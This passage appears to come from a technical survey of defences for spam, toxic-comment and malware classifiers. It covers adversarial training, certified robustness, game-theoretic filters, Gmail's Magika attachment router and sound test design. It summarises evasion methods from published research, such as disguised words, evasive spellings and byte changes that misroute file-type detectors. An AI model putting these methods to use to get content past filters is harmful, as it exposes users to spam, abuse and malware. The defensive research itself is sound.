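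Training on the mild mixture helped at fairly low error rates. In German, the retrained model was already slightly ahead when 2.4% of the words were wrong. The mixture didn't help with Reddit posts, because the unusual spellings there are often abbreviations, such as "catho" for the French "catholique", and training on single-letter errors doesn't prepare a model for those.

In comment moderation, too, the benefit of training on misspellings depends on their kind. Le and colleagues found that training on human misspellings helped little once attackers added machine-made ones. When Kang and colleagues trained on harsh machine-made misspellings, the benefit carried over to the milder ones people write. Sperduti and Moreo warn that artificial data usually contains too many misspellings of some kinds and goes out of date as language changes.

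### Toxic comments and a model that restores words

People evading a filter disguise the words that give them away, whereas typing errors affect words at random. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, imitated this evasion without access to the classifier under attack. They trained a simple word-counting model on 1.8 million public comments and took the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity. They disguised each of these words in a comment by scrambling it, using look-alike letters or replacing it with a similarly spelled word, and they padded the comment by repeating harmless phrases from it. Ten readers rated unaltered and altered comments, and they rated the altered ones as not significantly less toxic.

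One defence was to train on comments altered in the same way. The other was a *denoising* model, which learns to restore damaged text. Kurita and colleagues altered 70% of the words in ordinary text and trained a transformer to predict the originals from the letters and the surrounding words. Context matters because "duck" may be a bird or a disguised swear word. A classifier then uses the transformer's internal numbers, so the system doesn't have to choose one correction as a spelling corrector does. The table shows recall on Wikipedia comments.

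| Classifier | Plain comments | Disguised comments | Disguised, after training on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 34.4% | 63.2% |
| fastText | 90.2% | 48.5% | 64.3% |
| BERT | 91.4% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
| Denoising model | 89.4% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| BERT and denoising model, averaged | not reported | 72.5% | 79.9% |

Training on attacks recovered about half of what BERT had lost. It lowered BERT's recall on plain comments by only one point, so by the break-even formula it is worthwhile once about 6% of toxic comments carry this attack. But the reported scores imply that the training also raised the share of harmless comments BERT wrongly flagged, from about 8% to 9%, so the true break-even point is higher.

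Averaging BERT and the denoising model seems to add 12 points of recall even without training on attacks. Much of that came from flagging more comments, since the share of flagged comments that were toxic fell from about 59% to 50%. After training on attacks, the average still had 3.4 points more recall than BERT alone, with about the same precision. That gain is more convincing, and it plausibly arose because the denoising model handled altered letters better while BERT handled padding better.

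The test attack used the same word list as the training, which is the best case for the defender, because a real attacker can choose other words. To train the denoising model, the defender needs to know only which kinds of character change to expect, and Kurita and colleagues argue that few kinds leave a word readable.

### Learning from posts that got through

A platform could instead train on what its classifiers have missed. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, gathered 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers labelled offensive. They called the remaining 8.5 million an *evasion collection* and expected it to include many tweets that users or moderators had flagged but software had not.

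They built an attack by continuing to train a set of word embeddings on the collection, which moved evasive spellings closer to the offensive words they replace. For a sample of offensive words, the nearest substitute that got past Perspective rose on average from eleventh to third in the list of similar words. The attack removes words one at a time to see which matter most to a stand-in classifier, then tries the 20 nearest substitutes for each of those words, such as "shxt" for "shit". It lowered accuracy on offensive tweets by 11 to 46 points, depending on the classifier and the stand-in.

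Replacing unusual characters with standard ones didn't stop this attack, although it cut the average damage from an older attack that used look-alike characters from 37 points to 7. It is less clear how much the evasion collection contributed, because embeddings trained on ordinary tweets did as much damage or more against four of the five classifiers. Ordinary tweets evidently contain plenty of evasive spellings already.

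Rusert and colleagues propose regularly retraining classifiers on the latest collection of deleted tweets, but they didn't test this. Outsiders would lack reliable labels, because people delete tweets for many reasons, and a classifier trained to call all 8.5 million offensive would learn many patterns unrelated to offensiveness. The platform has records of which posts its moderators removed and why. Email providers could similarly use the delivered messages that users report as spam.

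### Predicting the cheapest change

All this training prepares a filter for disguises that somebody has already seen or invented. Dalvi and colleagues tried to work out the spammer's next move and adjust the filter before it came. In their game, every change to a message has a cost, and getting the message through has a value. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that satisfy

total drop in score ≥ score of the message − threshold

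and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. The filter then recalculates how common each kind of message will be in spam:

P′(message | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over every original that the spammer would turn into this message

Suppose a filter looks only for the words "funding" and "minutes" and blocks a message if spam is more than 20 times as likely as legitimate mail. The spammer gains 2 points if a message is delivered, but loses 1 point for adding "minutes" and 3 for replacing "funding". The table gives invented counts for 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages.

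| Words in the message | Legitimate | Spam as first written | Spam after the cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "funding" only | 30 | 720 | 0 |
| "funding" and "minutes" | 30 | 80 | 800 |
| "minutes" only | 470 | 20 | 20 |
| neither | 470 | 180 | 180 |

The ordinary filter blocks messages that contain "funding" but not "minutes", where spam is 24 times as common as legitimate mail. It delivers messages with both words, where the ratio is under 3. The spammer therefore adds "minutes" to all 720 blocked messages, and the filter catches no spam. Replacing "funding" would also work, but the spammer would lose more than it gains from delivery. A filter designed to account for this change blocks messages with both words, because the ratio there will be almost 27. It delivers messages with "funding" only, since spammers are no longer expected to send them. It catches 800 of the 1,000 spam messages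 and wrongly blocks 30 legitimate ones, as many as before.

Dalvi and colleagues ran the full game with a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 point for each word changed, so they could change up to 20 words in a message without a net loss. The results below count blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

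| Attack | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message, while the ordinary filter blocked two. As in the two-word example, it could let through messages that spammers were assumed not to send. Substituting synonyms was harder to undo than adding words.

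These results show how much a correct prediction of the attack helps, since the simulated spammer used exactly the attack the filter was designed for. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns with added words, they never reached a stable outcome. Once the filter was retrained to treat the added words as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them. After the next retraining, the filter no longer counted those words as signs of spam, and the spammer went back to them. A builder who discards old attack data at each retraining could fall into the same cycle.

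### When the filter commits first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the filter choose its weights knowing that senders would see them and respond. Economists call a game in which one side commits first and the other reacts a Stackelberg game. In the version that did best, a sender who starts with message x chooses the altered message x′ that minimises

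log(1 + e^score(x′)) + (ρ/2) × (distance between x′ and x)²

The first part grows with the spam score, so it represents the sender's loss from being blocked. The second part is a penalty for changing the message, and ρ sets the size of that penalty. Training selects the weights that minimize the filter's loss after all senders have responded in this way.

The formula treats honest senders the same as spammers, but honest senders have little reason to change their messages because their scores are already low. With ρ at 16, the model predicted that spammers would add about 10 words per message and delete about 12, while honest senders would make fewer than one change on average. A simpler version, in which the sender's loss rises linearly with the score, amounts to requiring a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

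Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on four collections of email in date order, three of which covered about three to seven years. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and measured F1 on the later mail, which they split into 20 periods per collection. Across all 80 periods, their best filter was significantly better than logistic regression in 57 and significantly worse in 5.

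They also built a filter for an opponent whose only aim is to cause the filter as much loss as possible. On real mail, this filter won 9 comparisons and lost 48 against the one that expected self-interested senders, who want their messages delivered and dislike changing them. Moving first mattered less. An earlier model in which both sides choose at the same time did about as well as the best filter, with 14 wins and 16 losses against it.

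The advantage almost disappeared on the fourth collection, which covered only about three months, so its old and new mail were similar. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 messages, so a large provider with millions of labelled messages might gain very little. Solving the game also took far more computation than logistic regression.

The senders in these collections couldn't respond to Brückner and Scheffer's filters because they had never encountered them. The mail changed over the years because of other filters, new products and new fashions in fraud. The test is good evidence that these filters lose accuracy more slowly when training data is scarce. It provides little evidence of how they would perform against a spammer who studies the filter and adapts, which is the situation the game describes.

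### What a disguise costs the spammer

Using either game requires knowing what a change costs the sender. Dalvi and colleagues thought each side could make a rough guess at the other's costs. Brückner and Scheffer had no information about the costs of individual messages, so they set them all equal.

The assumption persists in *strategic classification*, the study of people who change their details to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) calls it typical to assume that everyone has the same costs and that the classifier's builder knows them. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) proved in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that, for many kinds of cost, even a small error in estimating it can leave a classifier with trivial accuracy in the worst case.

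With the two-word filter, for example, delivery is worth 2 to the spammer, who adds "minutes" if that costs 1.9 but not if it costs 2.1. If the defender assumes 1.9 and the actual cost is 2.1, the spammer sends the 720 original messages unchanged and the adjusted filter delivers them all. It catches 80 of 1,000 spam messages, while the ordinary filter would have caught 720.

In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) replace the single guess with simulations of many spammers who have different costs and beliefs. They count how often each change is the spammer's best choice, and the filter uses those shares as probabilities. If half the simulated spammers add "minutes", the expected counts are 360 spam messages with only "funding" and 440 with both words. Those are 12 and about 15 times the number of legitimate messages with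 the same words. Both ratios are below the threshold of 20, so the filter delivers both groups.

The filter would have to block every message containing "funding" to be safe against both kinds of spammer. That catches 800 spam messages whatever the spammer's costs are, but it also blocks 60 legitimate ones instead of 30. It makes sense only if blocking a legitimate message is less than about 13 times as bad as missing a spam message. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of possible costs. This involves the same trade, because uncertainty about the spammer leads to more false positives or more missed spam.

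Attack data can reduce uncertainty about what each disguise costs the sender. A builder can restore the original text of a disguised message and run other possible disguises through the filter as it stood when the message was sent. If both a misspelling and an invisible character would have got "funding" through, and the sender chose the invisible character, it was probably cheaper for that sender. With many such choices, the builder could rank the disguises roughly by cost. If senders stop using a disguise that still works, it may have started to cost more than it earns.

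One weakness of the method is that spammers don't know the filter's weights and may use a trick because it came with their software, not because they compared it with others. Another is that the method depends on recovering the original wording. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) surveys methods for unknown incentives, some of which also need training data that nobody has manipulated. In email, the best source of such data may be the first messages of a campaign, before the sender has reacted to being blocked.

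Recent work tries to avoid assuming a known cost. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) uses simulations based on a real dataset to test a method that improves a classifier by trying small variations and measuring the results. On live email, each unsuccessful trial would let spam through or block legitimate mail. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers a firm that makes decisions in two rounds, with a separate cost for changing each feature. Separate costs suit email because a spammer can add a word far more easily than replace a working phone number or a sending domain with a good reputation.

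The constraints on attackers also change. Dalvi and colleagues penalized the attacker equally for using a synonym and adding a word, but a language model now supplies either for almost nothing. The remaining constraint is the damage to the message. When Rusert and colleagues showed readers 50 rewritten tweets, a majority judged that 31 had kept their full meaning and 17 had kept part of it. For a loan offer, the equivalent measure is the number of replies lost because of the disguise, which the spammer can count but the defender has to estimate.

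## Hardening against an attacker who searches for the weakest point

A classifier trained on predicted disguises remains vulnerable to those nobody predicted. In *adversarial training*, a program searches for the change that does the current classifier the most harm, and the classifier then trains on the result. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer on a given input. Both methods aim at worst-case robustness, but they usually require more computing time and reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary mail.

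### A search inside the training loop

Adversarial training looks for the weights, written θ, that solve

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)] }

The part in braces is L_worst, the worst-case loss defined earlier. The inner maximization searches for the most damaging permitted version of each message, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the versions found.

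Suppose the rules allow a one-character edit to "Fast funding approved, reply today". With only the 26 letters and the space, an attacker can write about 1,800 versions. The program scores them all with the current weights and finds that "fundng" lowers the spam score most. The update raises that version's score. On the next pass, the weakest point may be "approvd", so the program has to search again.

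Trying every version multiplies the computing for this message by roughly 1,800, and two edits would allow more than a million versions. Longer texts have more versions. News items in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) had up to 85,686 versions one edit away. Builders therefore try only some of the versions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which hardens a text model against character changes, tests a fixed number of candidates per sentence at each step. A filter trained against a weak search may fail against a better one, as Kannan and colleagues' image classifier did when Engstrom and colleagues searched for longer.

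The filter loses accuracy because it has to block every version of a spam message that the rules allow, including some that honest people write. The spam message "Funding approved, reply today" is one edit from "Finding approved, reply today", which an auditor might send to a colleague. The more edits the rules allow, the more honest messages match an edited version of some spam message.

A common shortcut is to change the numbers that represent a text instead of the text itself. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes this for a detector of harmful instructions in documents. The program may shift each number in a document's representation by up to a small amount ε, and a setting α fixes how much of the training data is attacked. This is fast, but the shifted numbers may not correspond to any text a person could write. The paper calls such attacks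 "very crude proxies" for real rewording, and the detector is also trained on malicious passages paraphrased by a language model.

### Abstract changes and working malware

PDF malware is a good test of this shortcut because a program can check whether an altered file still does its damage. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened several PDF malware detectors in two ways. The first was to generate evasions by changing the feature values directly. The second was to use EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real files, then runs the results in an isolated environment to confirm that they are still malicious. Both times, they added the successful evasions to the training data, retrained the detector, and repeated the process.

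Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, examine how the objects inside a PDF are connected. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which looks at content and details such as the author's name. One version uses numeric features, and the other records only whether each feature is present. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

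| Detector | No hardening | Trained on abstract changes | Abstract changes, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% | no training needed |

Training against abstract changes was enough for PDFRate but left the other two detectors open to about a third of the attacks. One likely reason is that abstract changes include some a real attacker can't make, such as removing the script that makes the file dangerous. Training against those changes makes the detector rely less on features that real malware has to keep.

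Tong and colleagues call these *conserved features*. Changing one of them alone breaks the attack. An example is the link that makes a PDF run a script when opened. They found only eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, and seven among Hidost's 961. Forbidding the abstract attacker to change them produced the improvement in the fourth column.

Standard statistical methods don't find conserved features reliably. When the researchers used such a method to select the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Harmless PDFs contain scripts too, so a conserved feature may be a poor sign of malware by itself. A detector that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files.

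Training against one real attack, even a strong one, prepared the detectors mainly for that attack, so the defence in the last column looks best only until the attack changes. The researchers tried MalGAN, which disguises malware by adding features of harmless files. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML's files stopped none of its attacks, while those trained on abstract changes with conserved features fixed stopped all of them. Another attack hid all of PDFRate's conserved features by writing the names of important PDF elements in an unusual encoding. A detector that used only those features stopped none of these attacks, but the one that had only held them fixed during training still stopped 98%.

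This is the strongest evidence for worst-case training, since training against the broad but unrealistic attacker protected better against unfamiliar attacks than training against the realistic one. But it comes from one file format, and hardening on abstract changes alone noticeably lowered the share of malware Hidost caught at very low false positive rates. A later comparison, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), covers text, malware and networks of hijacked computers. It reports that unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protect against realistic attacks only under specific conditions.

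For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest that the presence of a link or an attachment might be a conserved feature. The loan offer needs some way for the victim to respond, so a designer could let the simulated spammer change any word and use a different phone number in each email, but not leave the number out.

### A vote among shortened copies

Even a thorough inner search can miss the worst version of a message, whereas a certificate bounds the effect of every permitted version. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this for edit distance, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text. In the text experiments, an edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of a whole word, not a character.

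The filter makes thousands of copies of a message and deletes each word of each copy with a fixed probability p, say 90%. A classifier trained on text shortened in the same way then labels each copy. The filter returns the most common label.

Now suppose a spammer changes r words. In a share pʳ of the copies, the random deletions happen to remove all the changed words, and what is left is exactly what the original message could have produced. The spammer can influence only the other copies, so

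share of spam votes after the attack ≥ share before − (1 − pʳ)

The label can't change as long as the right-hand side stays above one half. The same reasoning covers inserted and deleted words, so deletion alone protects against all three kinds of edit.

For example, suppose a classifier is run on 4,000 copies of a 200-word spam email, each keeping about 20 words chosen at random. If it labels 3,900 of them spam, it would label at least 97% of all such copies spam, allowing for chance.

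| Words changed | Copies the change can't affect | Spam votes guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 50.1% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 44.8% |

The filter can certify this email for six changed words but not seven. The attacker might still fail with seven, since the calculation assumes that every vote the attacker could influence goes the wrong way. The filter may also certify a wrong label, so a piece of spam that it delivers by mistake could be certified for six words too.

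A unanimous vote wouldn't have helped, because 0.9⁷ is below one half. To certify more words, the filter has to delete more of the message. Deleting 95% allows up to 13 changed words, but leaves only about ten of the 200 words to classify. Short messages would have too few words left. Even with 90% deletion, 59% of the copies of the five-word loan offer would be empty.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. This enlarged the set of texts covered by a typical certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of accuracy. Each additional word edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, so even 30 orders of magnitude amount to only four or five more edited words, if edits are counted as in *CERT-ED*.

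### How far the certificates reach

Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify character edits with a different method, LipsLev, which calculates the most that one edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the gap is 2.4 and one edit can change it by at most 1, two edits can't change the label. This takes a single run of the model, but training has to limit the effect of each edit, which makes the classifier less sensitive to all changes in the text. The table compares the methods by the median distance they certified.

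| Test | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, certifiable classifier | Median certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin emails, *CERT-ED* | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| IMDB film reviews, *CERT-ED* | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Sleipnir2 malware, *RS-Del* | 98.9% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| VTFeed malware, *RS-Del* | 98.9% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| Sentences from film reviews, LipsLev | 87.2% | 66.6% | less than 1 character |

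The voting method works well on spam. The emails averaged 228 words, and many of those words suggest the same label, so a tenth of them is usually enough to classify the message. The median of six words is the highest possible when 90% of the words are deleted. Film reviews suit the method less well, because a review's meaning may depend on a single "not", which the deletions will often remove.

Malware files are much longer, so even 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of a typical file. When Huang and colleagues raised the deletion rate from 99.5% to 99.9%, the median rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

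LipsLev loses far more accuracy. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.7% on the film-review sentences, and the certifiable classifier kept only about a third of the ordinary one's advantage over that score. On news topics, LipsLev was 74.8% accurate, with 38.8% of all items classified correctly and provably safe against any one edit, and 13.9% against any two. Testing every possible one-edit change showed that 62.1% of items were classified correctly and safe, so the proof missed more than a third of them. The method also doesn't cover transformers.

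Studies of observed attacks describe spammers' disguises but seldom count the characters changed in each message, so the certified distances are easiest to compare with individual tricks.

| Disguise | Characters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character inside "funding" | 1 | 1 |
| "fundnig" | 2 | 1 |
| "fun ding" | 1 | 2 |
| "f-u-n-d-i-n-g" | 6 | 1 |
| "a p p r o v e d" | 7 | 8 |
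| 100 good words | several hundred | 100 |

A six-word certificate covers a long email with six misspelled keywords, however badly the spammer misspells them. It doesn't cover even one word with spaces between its letters, and it is far too small for a good word attack. LipsLev's certificate allows one or two character changes, which would cover a single hidden character or a swap, but LipsLev can certify only a minority of messages.

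Simpler defences can withstand larger changes from some of these tricks. Deleting invisible characters works no matter how many there are, and forbidding negative weights works no matter how many good words a spammer adds. The vote is most useful against what remains after cleaning, such as misspellings that a corrector can't repair.

The vote also helps against attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 SpamAssassin emails with several programs that searched for changes that would fool the classifier. Under TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, accuracy was 36.2% for the ordinary classifier and 95.5% for the vote. Under DeepWordBug, which alters characters, the figures were 80.2% and 94.3%. These results somewhat overstate the vote's advantage, because the researchers counted any attack still running after ten minutes as a failure, and attacks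 on the vote run slowly because it has to label many copies of each email.

That slowness is the main drawback. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose each label and 4,000 more to certify it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a quicker test that needs only one run of the model. They tune it on a sample of ordinary inputs so that only a small, chosen share of future inputs will pass even though an attacker has changed their label. On photographs, with that share set at 5%, 56% of inputs passed the quick test, while 70% received the full certificate. Choosing the label still took 50 runs, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51.

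The weaker guarantee holds on average over inputs that resemble the sample. But a spammer chooses which message to start from, and can keep sending one that the quick test gets wrong. The quicker method therefore loses some of the protection against a searching attacker that makes a certificate useful.

### Gmail's attachment router

The best-documented worst-case testing of a live email system concerns attachments. Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every file, so Gmail first compares files with known signatures, then uses file-type detectors to send each file to a scanner that specialises in, for example, PDFs or Windows programs. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network published by Google. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, examines what happens if an attacker disguises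 a file's type so that it goes to the wrong scanner.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. At the time, Gmail used the same weights that Google had published, so an attacker could search for damaging changes on a private copy without sending any email. The researchers ran this search on seven common formats, changing only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to misroute 90% of the files. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, the researchers misrouted all the files.

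They then tried to prevent this by running a private model that differed from the published one. When Gmail's model was retrained from a different random start, an attacker who prepared files on one substitute model and changed ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time. But an attacker can train many substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them.

| Defence | The attacker's answer | Result |
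|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | Train more substitutes | Nearly as effective as attacking the model directly |
| Read different parts of the file | Train up to 4,096 substitutes that read different parts | Over 90% success |
| Adversarial training | Change more bytes than the training allowed for | Nearly 100% success |
| Train the public model so that its gradients differ from the private one's | Train more models in the same way | Far fewer bytes needed for 90% success |

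Adversarial training was the only one of these that clearly reduced accuracy on unaltered files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training allowed for ten changed bytes, and below 90% for 15. A two-point loss means 20,000 more errors per million attachments. The protection ended almost exactly at the limit used in training, and malware authors have no particular reason to stay within it. Nobody looks at the comments in a malicious file, so changing 50 bytes may be no harder than changing ten.

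Gmail adopted a defence that uses a secret key to scramble the 1,536 bytes before the model reads them. It applies one round of the encryption standard AES to each block of 16 bytes. Ordinary AES uses at least ten rounds, which would leave the model almost nothing to learn. One round leaves enough of a pattern for a model trained on scrambled files to recognise their types with little loss of accuracy. A substitute model trained with a different key learns different patterns, so changes that fool it seldom fool Gmail's model. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

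The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the method, the model's design and how Google trained it, and has similar training data. Only the key and the private model's weights are secret. An attacker who had 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded against this defence 20% of the time.

The attacker had the exact model in the first test but only substitutes in the second, so the fall from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 doesn't measure how much sturdier the model became. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the private model and its key, or by sending a very large number of test files. Even random changes sometimes work if there are enough of them. The key is also harder to replace than a password, because a model trained on files scrambled with one key would need retraining for another.

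They argue that this is good enough. Researchers have failed for more than a decade to make neural networks immune to such attacks, so the practical aim is to make the model harder to fool until it is "no longer the weakest link". An attacker who finds Magika hard to fool will try something else, such as writing malware that the specialised scanner doesn't recognise.

The demonstration on Gmail supports this view, partly because it needed much more than the attack on Magika. The researchers got a malicious PDF delivered to an account of their own, but they had chosen one that popular antivirus programs didn't detect and altered it to get past older file-type checks. They had also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have had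 to restore the ending by hand. Gmail's simple rule about file names had therefore made the attack less useful before anyone hardened the model.

### When the price is worth paying

The Gmail defence took little effort because it denied the attacker a usable copy of the model instead of making the model robust. A designer should usually try that first. It isn't possible for a product that customers install on their own computers, since the key would be on the same machine. The case for adversarial training or certificates is strongest for these products.

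On the 1,000 SpamAssassin emails, the vote lowered accuracy on plain messages only from 97.6% to 97.2%. By the break-even formula, a / (a + b), the vote breaks even when about 2.7% of messages carry an attack like DeepWordBug, or about 0.7% carry one like TextFooler. The break-even share is higher for bulk spammers who reuse one trick instead of searching for each message's weak point.

The vote takes too much computing time for the largest providers. At 1,000 copies per message, a company that receives 10,000 emails a day would need to run its model 10 million times a day, which is manageable if the model is small. Gmail would need 50 trillion runs a day, assuming 50 billion emails a day as before. A change that needs less computing, such as RETVec, suits that scale better, although attacks that searched for misspellings still beat it almost half the time on news articles.

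Unlike average recall, a certificate provides protection that repeated attempts don't weaken. If a filter catches a message and certifies it for six words, it will also catch every version that differs by at most six words, no matter how many versions an attacker tries or how a program chooses them. This matters most where a single miss would do serious harm and someone has a reason to search for one, whether or not real attackers do so today.

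But the proof covers only messages within six words of one that the filter already recognises as bad. An intruder who poses as a supplier can write a new email that differs from every known fraud by more than that. A company would protect itself better against such an email by confirming changes to payment details by telephone than by increasing the certified distance.

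## Testing the defence and keeping it working after release

Most defences come without a proof that they work, so their builders rely on tests, and a careless test can make a useless filter look good. Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, describe a phishing filter they built as a graduation project. Its first text classifier caught 98.6% of the phishing in a test set drawn from the same collections as its training data, but only 0.8% of a separate set of real phishing emails. After they moved most of those real emails into the training data and made other changes, recall on the 369 they had held back rose to 87.3%. But those 369 came from the same collections as the new training data, so the filter may well do worse on phishing from elsewhere.

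### Splitting the messages

A filter in use always classifies mail that is newer than its training data, so its test mail should be newer too. A builder might train on mail from January to June and test on mail from July to September. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) shows how much other test designs can exaggerate a classifier's performance. In a study of 259,230 Android apps from five years, the performance of well-known malware detectors fell by up to 50% when the researchers trained only on older apps and kept the share of malware realistic. Malware comes in families, so a random split lets a detector train on one variant and then recognise related variants in the test.

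Testing with one cut-off date isn't enough, because some periods are easier than others. In one of the datasets in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), every malware classifier did clearly worse in 2016–2017 than in 2017–2018. The builder also has to set the threshold before looking at the test period. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes tuning it on the test data as a form of snooping, since nobody has that data before release. Even a threshold set in advance can fail if it is based on unrealistic data. Ismail and colleagues set one using artificial emails, and it wrongly flagged about 21% of messages when they applied it to real ones.

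The legitimate mail in a test should also come from the same period as the malicious mail. *AURA* (2026) tests an email classifier on phishing and spam from each year between 2015 and 2025. The classifier's F1 was 0.986 on the paper's own data and between 0.944 and 0.950 on two outside collections. But the legitimate mail in those tests came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so a classifier could separate it from the phishing and spam partly by its age or by Enron's business vocabulary.

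All messages from one campaign should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Ismail and colleagues give every message a fingerprint made from its subject line and first 100 characters, and keep messages with the same fingerprint together. Two messages that differ only in having "funding" or "fundnig" in the subject line would get different fingerprints, so the builder should undo as many disguises as possible before computing the fingerprints. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), who collected phishing websites for *PhreshPhish*, instead discard any test page that closely resembles a training page.

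Removing repeats from the test set can make a filter look worse than it will be in use, because old campaigns come back. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) makes this point about apps, whose new versions resemble old ones. But if the repeats stay in, nobody can tell whether the filter is memorising or generalising. A builder can report recall with the repeats, to estimate performance on next month's mail, and without them, to estimate performance on the next new campaign.

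The builder should also test the filter on attack types left out of training entirely. A filter trained on swapped letters and homoglyphs, for example, should be tested on inserted spaces, and the builder can repeat the test with a different type left out each time. Ismail and colleagues compared ways of combining the scores of their filter's parts. At a false positive rate of 1%, a trained combiner reached 99% recall and a simple weighted average reached 63%. When they kept whole families of artificial emails out of training, the trained combiner's advantage collapsed because it had memorised the families.

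Protection sometimes carries over to types of attack that a defence wasn't trained on. The defence in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a model that rewrites altered text, was trained only on synonym substitutions but also helped against attacks that change characters. However, small changes in the restrictions on the attacker can matter more than the type of attack. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested defences that correct or group misspellings in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Relaxing one of the usual restrictions could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%. These restrictions rule out ordinary edits such as adding or deleting a space.

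The builder can report recall separately for plain spam, familiar disguises and the types of disguise left out of training, each at the same false positive rate. A single average would hide a bad result on a rare disguise. Measuring the false positive rate takes a lot of legitimate mail. If a filter flags none of 1,000 legitimate messages, its true rate could still be 0.3%. With 100,000 messages, a rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false positives, give or take 20, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 0.2%.

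### Letting someone who knows the defence attack it

A fixed set of disguised messages can't show how well a filter will withstand someone who studies it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. The papers claimed that the defences withstood even white-box attacks. Seven of the defences did well in tests because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Attack programs that follow the gradient failed, even though changes that would fool the classifiers still existed.

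Athalye and colleagues got around each obstacle. Some defences cleaned the image with a step that had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image was nearly the same as the original, the researchers ran this step as usual but calculated the gradient as though it had changed nothing. When a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They kept to the limits on the attacker set in each defence's paper. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six defences and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences that didn't depend on broken gradients both used adversarial training, and their accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%.

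Their paper also lists signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons, and most of these apply to text. If random misspellings get past a filter more often than a guided search does, or ten edits work no better than two, the search is probably faulty, and its low success rate is not evidence of robustness. With no limit on edits, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole message.

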